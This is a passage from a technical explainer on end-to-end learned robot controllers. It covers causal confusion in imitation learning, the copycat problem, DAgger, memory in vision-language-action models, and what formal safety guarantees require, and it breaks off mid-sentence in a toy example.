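# Causal models and formal guarantees for learned robot controllers

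## What learned controllers, causal models and guarantees are

A robot controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers conventionally divide this work among separate programs. In a self-driving car, for example, one program detects lane markings, another plans a path and a third steers along it. An end-to-end controller instead uses a single neural network, trained as one piece, that takes in raw sensor data (usually camera images) and outputs actions. Such networks now control cars, robot arms and humanoids.

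Developers of learned robot controllers lack two things that engineers of safety-critical machines normally want. One is a causal model, an explicit account of which quantities influence which, good enough to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. The other is a guarantee that the robot will stay within stated limits. Training provides neither, because it rewards a network for choosing actions that match or succeed on the training data, and a network can do that without containing a separable description of causes and without anyone being able to prove what it will do on the next image. Researchers disagree about how to add the causal model and the guarantee after training, and some doubt that the causal model is needed at all.

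### How developers train an end-to-end controller

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method. An expert, typically a person driving the car or operating the arm by remote control, performs the task while a computer records the sensor data and the expert's actions. Developers then adjust the network's weights θ until it assigns high probability to the recorded actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, states this as a quantity to maximise; with the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the loss is

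L(θ) = −Σ log π(a(t) | h(t), g; θ)

where π is the controller, a(t) the expert's action at time t, h(t) the history of observations and actions up to that moment, and g the task. For a single continuous command, developers often minimise the squared difference between the network's command and the expert's instead. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, did this for steering at the chip company NVIDIA. They expressed the command as 1/r, with r the turning radius, because r itself becomes infinite on a straight road.

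Neither loss includes a term for the action's effects. A command that matches the expert's counts as correct whether the network derived it from the road ahead or from something that accompanies the right action, such as a lit brake light on the dashboard. Bojarski and colleagues regarded the network's freedom to choose its own features as an advantage, since engineers choose intermediate goals like lane detection partly because people can interpret them, and those goals need not produce the best driving. But they also noted that nobody can cleanly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that steers. So an engineer who wants to check "distance to the road edge" has no labelled place to look for it.

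Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The controller acts, in a simulator or in the world, and receives a numerical reward r(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a. Training searches for the controller with the largest expected total reward, E[Σ r(s(t), a(t))]. Model-based variants also learn to predict the environment and plan with those predictions, while model-free variants learn directly from the rewards. Training therefore takes the consequences of actions into account, though in the model-free case only through the reward. Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can break things, as Zhu points out, so developers rely on simulators and then have to deal with the differences between simulator and reality.

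The largest current controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), pretrained networks that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Most of the well-known ones still rely on cloning. The earlier models RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA represent each movement as a series of discrete tokens and predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word. Zhu classes all of them as supervised learners that neither model the environment's dynamics explicitly nor maximise reward. Newer training recipes combine losses. X Square Robot (2026), a company in Shenzhen, trains its Wall-OSS-0.5 model with both cross-entropy on action tokens, which is the log-probability loss above, and flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a continuous sequence of movements.

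End-to-end steering goes back almost four decades. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network with 1,217 inputs and 29 hidden units, trained on 1,200 simulated road images, that steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of Carnegie Mellon's campus at half a metre per second. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported training in under five minutes from a human driver's responses, and speeds of up to 20 miles per hour. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues used about 72 hours of recorded driving and a network of some 250,000 parameters to steer a car on public roads. By 2026 the approach had spread from steering vehicles to controlling whole robots. Google DeepMind says its vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2 can control anything from tabletop arms to full-body humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind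 unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Meituan trained a model on 15,060 hours of trajectories from 12 types of robot. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims more than a million hours of first-person human video for a model that predicts both the next image and the next action.

### The closed loop

While a robot runs, its actions change what its camera will record next. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write this closed loop as

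s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

Here s(t) is the physical state at time t. For a car, this is its position and speed and the positions of whatever is near it. The camera P maps the state to an image, the controller C maps the image to an action, and the dynamics f map the state and the action to the next state. The equation leaves out memory, instructions and random noise. A VLA that receives an instruction and several past frames needs a more detailed equation with the same three parts.

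Some of these parts are much easier to analyse than others. Mechanics gives a usable f for a car on a dry road, but a much poorer one for a robot hand pressing on cloth. Every weight in C is known, but C is an enormous function. P has no equation, because nobody can write down how a physical scene becomes a grid of pixels.

Because of this loop, accurate predictions on recorded data are also not enough to establish how a robot will behave. A small steering error leaves the car slightly off-centre, so the next image differs a little from those recorded while the expert drove, and the next command may be worse. Pomerleau warned in 1989 that a network needs examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of good driving. Bojarski and colleagues created such examples by shifting and rotating the recorded images and changing each steering label to one that would bring the car back into position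 within two seconds.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a graph and a set of functions called mechanisms. Each node of the graph is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and some unobserved noise. A causal model differs from an ordinary statistical model, which can also have a graph, because it has a rule for interventions. Under this rule, as set out in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), an intervention, written do(x), forces a variable X to the value x by replacing the function that determines X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged.

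Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the gauge on an espresso machine. Its reading x is good evidence about the boiler pressure y. If somebody breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure stays where it was. So p(y | do(x)) equals p(y), while p(y | x) does not. (Lower-case p stands for probability, capital P for the camera.)

A causal relationship between two variables is harder to spot when a third variable, called a confounder, influences both. Suppose that human operators move 1,000 objects with a remote-controlled arm. Half of the objects are fragile, and the operators slow down for most of those.

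| | Arm moves slowly | Arm moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile objects | 450 moved, 90 broken (20%) | 50 moved, 20 broken (40%) |
| Sturdy objects | 50 moved, 1 broken (2%) | 450 moved, 18 broken (4%) |
| All objects | 500 moved, 91 broken (18.2%) | 500 moved, 38 broken (7.6%) |

Over all objects, slow movement goes with more than twice as much breakage. Yet for each kind of object slow movement halves the risk. To find out what would happen if the arm always moved slowly, one has to weight the two kinds by how common they are overall, and ignore how often each of them happened to receive slow treatment. With z for the kind of object:

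p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. For slow movement, the second formula gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, and for fast movement, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%. This correction works because the log records which objects were fragile. If the log contained only speed and breakage, collecting more of the same data would never recover the effect.

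Someone who only wants to forecast breakage under the same operators should use the misleading correlation, so learning it is not a flaw in the algorithm. Kaddour and colleagues argue that, in machine learning generally, a model that ignored such associations would discard information. Relying on them becomes a problem when the process that generated the data changes.

Developers can sometimes break an unwanted correlation by intervening during training, as Pomerleau did in 1989. One input to his network indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. The two almost always agree, so the network could have scored well by copying the input, without learning anything about roads. Pomerleau therefore set that input at random early in training, which forced the network to get the answer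 from the image.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, arranges causal questions on three levels. The first, association, covers what we can infer from observation, such as how likely an object is to be broken given that the arm moved slowly. The second, intervention, covers the effects of actions, such as how likely an object is to break if we make the arm move slowly. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a fragile object that broke when the arm moved fast would have survived a slow move.

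Answers on a lower level do not, in general, determine answers on a higher one. The table shows this for the step from seeing to doing, and the same numbers show it for the step from doing to hindsight. Even if a perfect experiment established that fragile objects break 20% of the time at low speed and 40% at high speed, the chance that an object broken at high speed would have survived at low speed could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. It is 50% if every object that breaks at low speed would also break at high speed, and 100% if no object would break at both speeds. A causal model with fully specified functions can answer the question, because one can infer the noise terms from what happened, change the speed, and recompute the outcome.

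### What a guarantee consists of

Any guarantee needs a model of the system, a specification, and an argument that the model satisfies the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls these the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives a textbook example small enough to show all three.

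A car at position x approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. The model is elementary mechanics: the car can accelerate at a rate A, it can brake at a rate b, and it chooses afresh at least every ε seconds. The specification is that x never exceeds m. The controller may brake at any time, but may accelerate only when

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

The right-hand side divided by 2b is the distance the car covers if it accelerates for one full period and then brakes to a standstill. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the car needs 10 metres to stop, and the rule permits acceleration only if at least about 11.4 metres remain. The argument is by induction. The car starts out able to stop in time, and every permitted choice preserves that ability, so the car never passes the sign, however long it drives.

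The proof covers infinitely many situations, but only within the model. A camera-driven car is not given m, so its software has to find the sign in the image. Fulton and colleagues write that proofs of this type assume that the relevant state is available as symbols, that the designer knows what every agent in the scene might do, and that the motion model is accurate. They expect all three assumptions to fail in real autonomous systems.

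In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain that a guarantee about a model implies a guarantee about the real machine if the assumptions connecting the model to the machine and its surroundings hold. If those assumptions fail, the theorem remains true but guarantees nothing about the machine. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that authors rarely state their assumptions about neural components explicitly. This omission is especially concerning for end-to-end controllers, which are almost entirely neural. The monograph *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) likewise treats the match between assumptions and formal model as the most significant barrier to certification.

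Specifications come in two basic kinds. Safety, in the narrow sense used in formal methods, means that bad things never happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A robot usually needs both kinds, because it could satisfy many safety specifications by never moving. Geng and colleagues, for example, require a simulated car never to collide and to stop within a set distance of the vehicle in front.

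Arguments that a model meets its specification differ in strength. A proof over all cases, which is verification in the strict sense, shows that the model meets the specification for every input or starting state in a stated set. A probabilistic bound shows that the chance of a violation stays below a stated number. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. This is weaker because the estimate may still be inaccurate at any given moment.

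Test results cover only the situations that were tested. In the best-known result from Bojarski and colleagues, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. In simulation, they counted each human takeover as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, and by that rule 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. They left methods for verifying the network's robustness to future work.

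Tests can support a probabilistic bound when combined with an assumption about the future. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention. One may infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, since other drivers could become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

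### How the two problems connect

A safety guarantee is a claim about what will happen when the robot acts, so it is a claim about interventions. The dynamics f give what follows when the action is set to a in state s. Logs of human operation instead record what followed when a person chose a, possibly for reasons that the logs omit. Suppose the logs for the remote-controlled arm don't record which objects were fragile. Someone who used the logged breakage rates as the model could validly prove that an arm that always moves fast breaks 7.6% of its objects, when the true figure is 22%. The specification can also involve causation. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that "never cause harm to a person" becomes a formal requirement only once somebody has defined both harm and causing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes probabilistic causal models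 among the candidate world models for guarantees, alongside sound abstractions of physical laws, and describes them as still challenging to construct.

Researchers have responded in five main ways. Some want to build an explicit causal model into the controller or its training. Others argue that a controller that works in a wide enough range of conditions must already contain a causal model, even if no one built one in. A third group tries to prove properties of the trained network itself, including its behaviour in the closed loop. A fourth group leaves the network unproved and relies for its guarantee on a shield, a separate component that checks each proposed action while the robot runs and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. A fifth group uses statistical evidence from large numbers of trials in a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

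## How training on demonstrations mistakes effects for causes

A camera inside a car films the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A developer uses behavioural cloning to train two identical networks, one on the whole image and one on the image with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the driver's actions well on the recordings. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only when the indicator is already lit.

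This illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. The paper defines causal misidentification as what happens when cloned controllers fail because they misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. Its main symptom is that a controller gets worse when developers give it more information.

A causal graph shows how this mistake arises. At each moment the controller observes a set of variables X(t). Some of them, like a pedestrian on the road, cause the expert's action A(t). Others, like the brake indicator, are nuisance variables that don't affect it. The previous state and action influence all of these variables and together act as a confounder. Braking switches the indicator on, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the indicator correlates with the next action without influencing it.

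In the recordings, the expert chose the previous action, but once the cloned controller takes over, it chooses that action itself, so the correlation between the indicator and the right action may no longer hold. De Haan and colleagues argue that a controller has to match p(A | do(X)) to be robust against every shift of this type. This quantity describes what the expert would do if somebody set the observed variables from outside. Switching the indicator on by hand would not make a driver brake, so a controller that matched this quantity would ignore the indicator. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a model can match the expert on all such interventions only if it has the right list of causes.

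### Why held-out data does not reveal the fault

In an invented example, an expert drives for 200 time steps. A hazard is present for 20 consecutive steps, and the expert brakes on exactly those steps. The light shows whether the expert braked on the previous step.

| Hazard | Light | Steps | Expert | Rule "brake if the light is on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 19 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Present | Off | 1 | Brakes | Drives on |
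| Absent | On | 1 | Drives on | Brakes |
| Absent | Off | 179 | Drives on | Drives on |

The rule agrees with the expert on 198 of 200 steps, or 99%. But when the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the car doesn't brake and the light stays off. The car goes through the hazard at full speed. If the light had come on even once, the car would have kept braking forever.

Developers usually test a network on held-out data, recordings they kept out of training. But the same expert made those recordings, and the light is just as reliable in them, so the rule scores 99% again. A controller that ignores all its inputs and never brakes scores 90%. Adding the light therefore raises the held-out score by nine points without changing how the controller drives.

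### The experiments

De Haan and colleagues added such a cue to five simulated tasks: Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They recorded experts trained by reinforcement learning, then used these recordings to train two sets of networks with the same architecture. One set also received the expert's previous action as input, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. The other set received random noise in its place or the unaltered screen.

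All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out data. In use, the networks without the cue approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the cue had lower held-out loss but collected less reward.

These cues were artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result with a natural one. Dequan Wang and colleagues had trained two networks of the same design in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one of which also received the car's own past positions.

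| | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts. It cannot fall below 1, so these figures are presumably on a logarithmic scale. Adding history improved the predictions but roughly doubled the collisions. However, the collision counts varied widely, and Wang and colleagues did not set out to test a causal hypothesis. De Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence that misidentification is common in realistic settings. Misidentification would produce this pattern, but so would other causes, discussed later.

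De Haan and colleagues concluded that finding the nuisance variable requires intervention, because statistical analysis of the recordings alone is not enough. The usual method tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. They tried this on Mountain Car. On their own, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled out all of them as causes. It fails because the physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action already fix the current state, which then adds no information about the action.

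### Searching for the inputs that matter

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, they describe the observation by n separate variables and attach a switch to each. A setting of all the switches is a mask, which keeps some variables and blanks the others, and there are 2^n masks. Every mask is a hypothesis about which variables cause the expert's actions. Training a separate network for each would be hopeless, since 30 variables already give more than a billion masks. So they train a single network f that receives the masked observation together with the mask, and draw masks uniformly at random during training:

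minimise the average over masks G of loss( f(X ⊙ G, G), A )

Here ⊙ blanks the variables whose switch is off. The result is one network that behaves as a different controller for each mask.

The second stage searches for the right mask using either trial runs or expert queries. With trial runs, the algorithm draws a mask, runs the corresponding controller for one episode and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a linear regression of reward on the switches, then draws masks with higher predicted reward more often. The regression has one coefficient per variable, so the search has to estimate n numbers instead of 2^n. With expert queries, the algorithm collects situations in which the controllers for different masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and scores each mask by how well its controller agrees with the expert's answers.

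The invented example has two variables and so four masks. Suppose a run scores 1 if the car brakes for the hazard and 0 if it doesn't, and that the network wrongly relies on the light whenever the light is in its input. Only the mask that keeps the hazard and blanks the light then scores 1. A regression over the four masks gives the hazard a coefficient of +0.5 and the light −0.5, so the search selects the right mask.

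On Mountain Car and Hopper, trial runs found the true causes within tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, they restored reward to the level a controller would get from the same encoding of the screen without the planted cue. Expert queries helped on Mountain Car and Hopper but not on the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues attribute to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. Where queries helped, only a few were needed. DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the situations the learner encounters, needed hundreds of queries on Mountain Car and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

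The method requires disentangled inputs, in which each number describes one thing. To test how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues rotated Mountain Car's three input numbers so that each became a mixture of position, velocity and previous action. No mask can then remove the previous action without also removing something useful. Reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images are far more entangled than these rotated inputs. For the Atari games, the researchers first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Nothing guarantees that a similar compression of a street scene would put the pedestrian and the brake light into different numbers.

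Trial runs also need a setting where failure is safe, because about half of the masks tried at the start hide any given cause, including the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues say they validated the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings, and it has had much less influence than the diagnosis.

### The copycat problem

Developers seldom give a network its previous action on purpose, but they do give it several past camera frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Two frames are often enough to infer the previous action.

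Wen, Lin and colleagues named this result the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They argue that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can easily recover past actions from the observation history. In their example of a car waiting at a red light, a controller that repeats its previous action predicts every step of the demonstration correctly except the one when the light turns green and the driver pulls away. If that controller drove the car, it would never leave the light. Wen and colleagues believe this problem explains many reported cases of causal misidentification, and they point out that all of de Haan and colleagues' experiments were of this type.

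To look for copying, they trained controllers on two-frame histories for six simulated robots, then trained a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a controller copies, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's. The controllers' actions were easier to predict on all six robots. On the simulated humanoid, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the cloned controller. Controllers with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

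The measure behind that correlation can't fully separate copying from other ways of getting stuck. Some of the cloned "half-cheetah" robots never started to move, and a robot that stands still has perfectly predictable actions whatever the reason. Wen and colleagues give more direct evidence in frames of a two-legged walker falling over, with its right knee staying extended when it should bend.

The next action resembles the previous one, so removing all trace of the previous action would be a mistake. Wen and colleagues therefore train an adversary, a network that predicts the previous action from the controller's internal encoding and the correct next action. They train the controller's encoder to make that prediction fail. Because the adversary already receives the next action, removing information that the two actions share would not make its predictions worse. The encoder therefore learns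 to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. This method needs no further access to the expert or the environment and no disentangled inputs, but the developer must know in advance which nuisance variable to target.

Other remedies have the same requirement. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), the developers of the driving system ChauffeurNet hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. When de Haan and colleagues tried this kind of random hiding, it helped on Mountain Car and Hopper, though less than their own method did, and it helped on only one of the three Atari games. A network can also recover a removed cue from another input. The drone controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied the last velocity command it had sent. When the developers withheld that command, the network relied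 instead on the measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information and which a drone can hardly do without.

### Is this a causal problem at all?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that the driving failures occur, but attribute them to ordinary distribution shift rather than to mistaking effects for causes. They argue that feedback from the controller's actions to its own inputs makes the shift worse.

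Spencer and colleagues' formal objection is that nothing is confounded in these experiments, because the controller observes everything that the expert's action depends on. The log of the remote-controlled arm, by contrast, could leave out which objects were fragile. Conditional on the full observation, the nuisance variable has no association with the action, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data covering all combinations of the variables would learn to ignore it. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame finite data and networks that cannot represent the expert's behaviour exactly. They agree that de Haan and colleagues would be right if the expert responded to something the controller can't observe, and that no amount of data would help in that case. Later causal methods concentrate on cases of this kind.

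The table for the braking car supports their formal point. The light and the hazard differ in two of its 200 rows, and in both the expert's action matches the hazard, so the data show which one the expert responds to. But a network that ignores those rows loses only 1% of its score, and a light is much easier to detect than a hazard.

A 1% error can turn into total failure because one mistake can lead to many more. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action per step on the expert's data, and T the number of steps. The first mistake can happen at any step, and it may take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where every remaining action could be wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as T²ε. If training covered the states that the controller itself reaches, the figure would be about Tε. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this would reduce the expected number of mistakes from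 100 to 0.1.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish cases by how well the expert covers the controller's states. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the controller visits a state and how often the expert does. They prove that cloning makes at most

min( T·C·u·ε, T²ε )

more mistakes than the expert, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right afterwards (1, if we simply count wrong actions). In the invented example, the expert spends one step in the state "hazard present, light off". The car that never brakes spends 20 steps there, assuming the hazard lasts as long as before. So C is 20, and the bound is 200 × 20 × 0.01 = 40 mistakes. The car actually makes 20.

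This suggests a repair that needs no causal graph. We can run the controller in a simulator, estimate how often it visits each state, and give more weight to the expert's recorded steps in states that the controller visits more often than the expert did. With those weights, the single step "hazard present, light off" counts 20 times, and the light rule's measured error rises from 1% to 10%, which is its true error on the road. The repair requires a finite C. If the controller reaches a state that the expert never visited, there are no recorded steps to reweight, and somebody has to ask the expert what to do there.

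Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate much of a gain in practice, because plain cloning already did well on the standard benchmarks. With 25 expert trajectories, clones scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487. They also say they repeated experiments in which earlier researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This undermines the planted-cue experiments as proof of a deep obstacle, but it doesn't cast doubt on the failures on real roads, which Spencer and colleagues take seriously and want better benchmarks for.

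Both accounts predict that a controller will rely on a cue that its own actions later invalidate, and that more held-out testing would not catch the problem. De Haan and colleagues propose identifying the right variables, whereas Spencer and colleagues propose correcting the mix of states. Experiments on robots with longer memories have since provided some evidence on which fix matters more.

### Whether long histories still hurt

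Many tasks are impossible without memory. For example, a robot that has searched a drawer and closed it can't tell from the current image that it has already looked there. But most robot controllers in 2025 and 2026 used only the current image or a very short window of recent images, largely because of the problems above.

Diffusion policies have become common since 2020. They refine random noise into a sequence of actions, whereas older controllers output a single averaged action. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on both kinds. The older kind still over-copied, but the diffusion policies' actions depended on their previous actions much less than the expert's did. The diffusion policies still performed worse when they received 16 past observations, so copying can't be the whole explanation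 for why past observations hurt performance. Torne and colleagues got better results by training the network to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Wen and colleagues had recommended.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on a real two-armed robot, in tasks that all require memory. The paper's own method, Big Picture Policies, gives the controller the current image and a few key frames, such as the moment a drawer opened. A separate vision-language model picks out the key frames.

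| Success rate | Stacking puzzle | Mug replacement | Marshmallows | Drawer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 6.5% | 0% | 40% | 11.1% |
| Plain history | 21% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| History with past-action prediction | 52% | 40% | 35% | 0% |
| Key frames | 56% | 60% | 65% | 33.3% |

Adding plain history worsened performance in two of the four tasks, even though no controller can do these tasks reliably without memory. In the marshmallow task, a controller with history sometimes moved its empty gripper to the bowl and made a dropping motion, as if replaying a demonstration.

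Sobol Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Human operators demonstrate only a small fraction of them, mostly without mistakes. In one experiment that tests this directly, a simulated robot has to type a seven-digit password, so it needs to know how many buttons it has already pressed. The researchers added a training loss that forced the network to encode this number. Accuracy on held-out expert recordings rose, but on the robot's own runs, accuracy in estimating the number fell from 86% to 18%, and successful entries fell from 56% to 19%.

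This result counts against the idea that naming the right variable will cure the problem. The number of buttons pressed is a true cause of the correct next action, and the training loss explicitly included it, but the network learned to compute it from features that accompany it only when an expert performs the task smoothly. The result supports Spencer and colleagues, at least for memory in cloned controllers. So does the mug task, where plain history caught up with key frames once there were enough demonstrations, although its performance got worse with the first additional ones.

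More data may not always be practical. Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, built a toy task in which the controller sees its goal once, at a random moment, and has to act on it later. Success fell as the controller had to remember the goal for longer, and seemed to level off even as they added demonstrations. On their simulated and real robots, feeding in every past frame gave 0% success. A smaller selection of frames worked better, but these controllers often remembered correctly and then moved imprecisely, going to the right drawer but slightly missing the handle. Dashora and colleagues suspect that each additional frame harms generalisation more than it helps memory. When they compressed the history into a learned summary, success averaged 91.5%, compared with 66.8% for key frames.

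The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave a VLA up to about a minute of its own past video, with no special memory component, and found no loss on general tasks that don't need memory. On one memory benchmark, the controller succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the best of three alternative memory designs on the same underlying network. It also seemed to use the right events, since masking one completed pick-and-place movement in the video lowered its count of completed movements by exactly one.

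Two features of this system might explain the difference. Its underlying model had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary video, which contains a far wider range of histories than any set of robot demonstrations. The part of the network that generates movements also receives the history only through the internal representation of one short sentence, such as a description of the current sub-task, which leaves less room for incidental details. Success on a physical robot was lower, at 58.3% and 70.0% on two tasks.

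Other memory systems do less well under similar tests. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a two-armed robot faced the same scene after different histories. It chose the target that fitted its history in 6 of 32 runs of one task and 8 of 32 runs of another. Swapping the history changed the robot's joint movements about a ninth as much as changing the random seed did. Developers also disagree about which part of the past to keep. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) discards old images as redundant and potentially confusing, but supplies the record of past actions, which Wen and colleagues tried to suppress, as a sign of how far the task has progressed.

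Long histories therefore still hurt controllers trained from scratch on a modest number of demonstrations. The evidence on whether large pretrained models avoid this problem consists of a few results from one year.

### What changes when the controller acts during training

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, directly addresses the mismatch between the expert's states and the controller's. Developers first clone the expert as usual. They then let the clone act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these states and actions to the training data, retrain and repeat.

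In the invented example, the clone drives for 200 steps with the light off, and the expert marks "brake" on the 20 steps with the hazard. Over the combined 400 steps, the light rule is wrong 22 times, so its error rises from 1% to 5.5%, while braking for the hazard is still right every time. Nobody had to know that the light was the problem. As Spencer and colleagues recount, the number of mistakes under DAgger grows only as Tε, even in the worst case.

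The drawback is that this method takes up the expert's time. A person has to say quickly what they would do in situations they aren't controlling, without feeling the result, which is hard to do well. In a car, it may also mean letting a bad controller drive. *Aero-VPA* avoids this by using a planning program as the expert. The program has information that the drone's network lacks, labels every state the drone visits, and takes over when a safety check fails.

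Reinforcement learning also stops a controller from relying on this kind of cue. A car that follows the light rule never brakes, so it hits the hazard and loses reward, and training moves away from the rule. De Haan and colleagues observed something close to this with GAIL, a method that runs the controller in its environment and rewards it for producing trajectories that resemble the expert's. On Hopper, adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for their mask search, and it never performed above chance on the Atari games.

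A controller that acts during training intervenes on its own actions. This breaks false correlations that depend on those actions, such as those involving the brake light, the car's speed and the previous command. It doesn't break correlations that hold regardless of what the controller does. If every hazard in the training environment happens to stand next to a yellow sign, a controller that brakes at yellow signs will earn full reward and agree fully with the expert, however long it trains there.

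*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that learned from demonstrations to pick up a red cube and pass it from one gripper to the other. Its performance dropped drastically after a mild change to the scene, because the controller depended on the cube's surroundings as well as the cube. More training in the original scene would presumably not have helped, since the surroundings would have remained a reliable cue.

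Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, separated the two kinds of shift in a driving experiment. They trained 21 modern network designs and a simple baseline on about five hours of recordings from a full-size car, using only summer and winter data. Like Bojarski and colleagues, they added examples of recovering from a bad position. Each network then steered in a simulator built from real recordings, 200 times per condition. In summer and winter, all the designs drove about equally well, and the gap between held-out error and driving performance disappeared. It returned in autumn, in spring and at night for almost every design. Lechner and colleagues suggest that more varied data would reduce this gap more than a better network would.

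## The case for building in an explicit causal model

Some researchers think that recorded data will never be enough by itself, and that a controller needs an explicit causal model, which its developers either supply or find through experiments. They argue that recordings of an expert are observations, the first of Pearl's three levels, while a robot that picks its own actions needs answers about interventions, the second level. The computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every causal model, observations do not determine the effects of interventions, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

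Answering a question about interventions therefore requires an assumption or an experiment in addition to the recordings. The breakage log from the remote-controlled arm gave the right answer only under the assumption that nothing except fragility influenced both speed and breakage. Minimizing the cloning loss involves neither such an assumption nor an experiment. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) state that if demonstrations leave out variables that matter, it is generally impossible to work out the expert's decision rule from them without further assumptions.

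*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with a toy problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the right box. A developer fits a model to the choices and outcomes from many rounds, without recording the arrangement. The model is a perfect predictor of the expert. It predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and will then find the prize with probability 1.

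Now the developer lets the model choose. Without information about the arrangement it picks at random, say box 1. If the model conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

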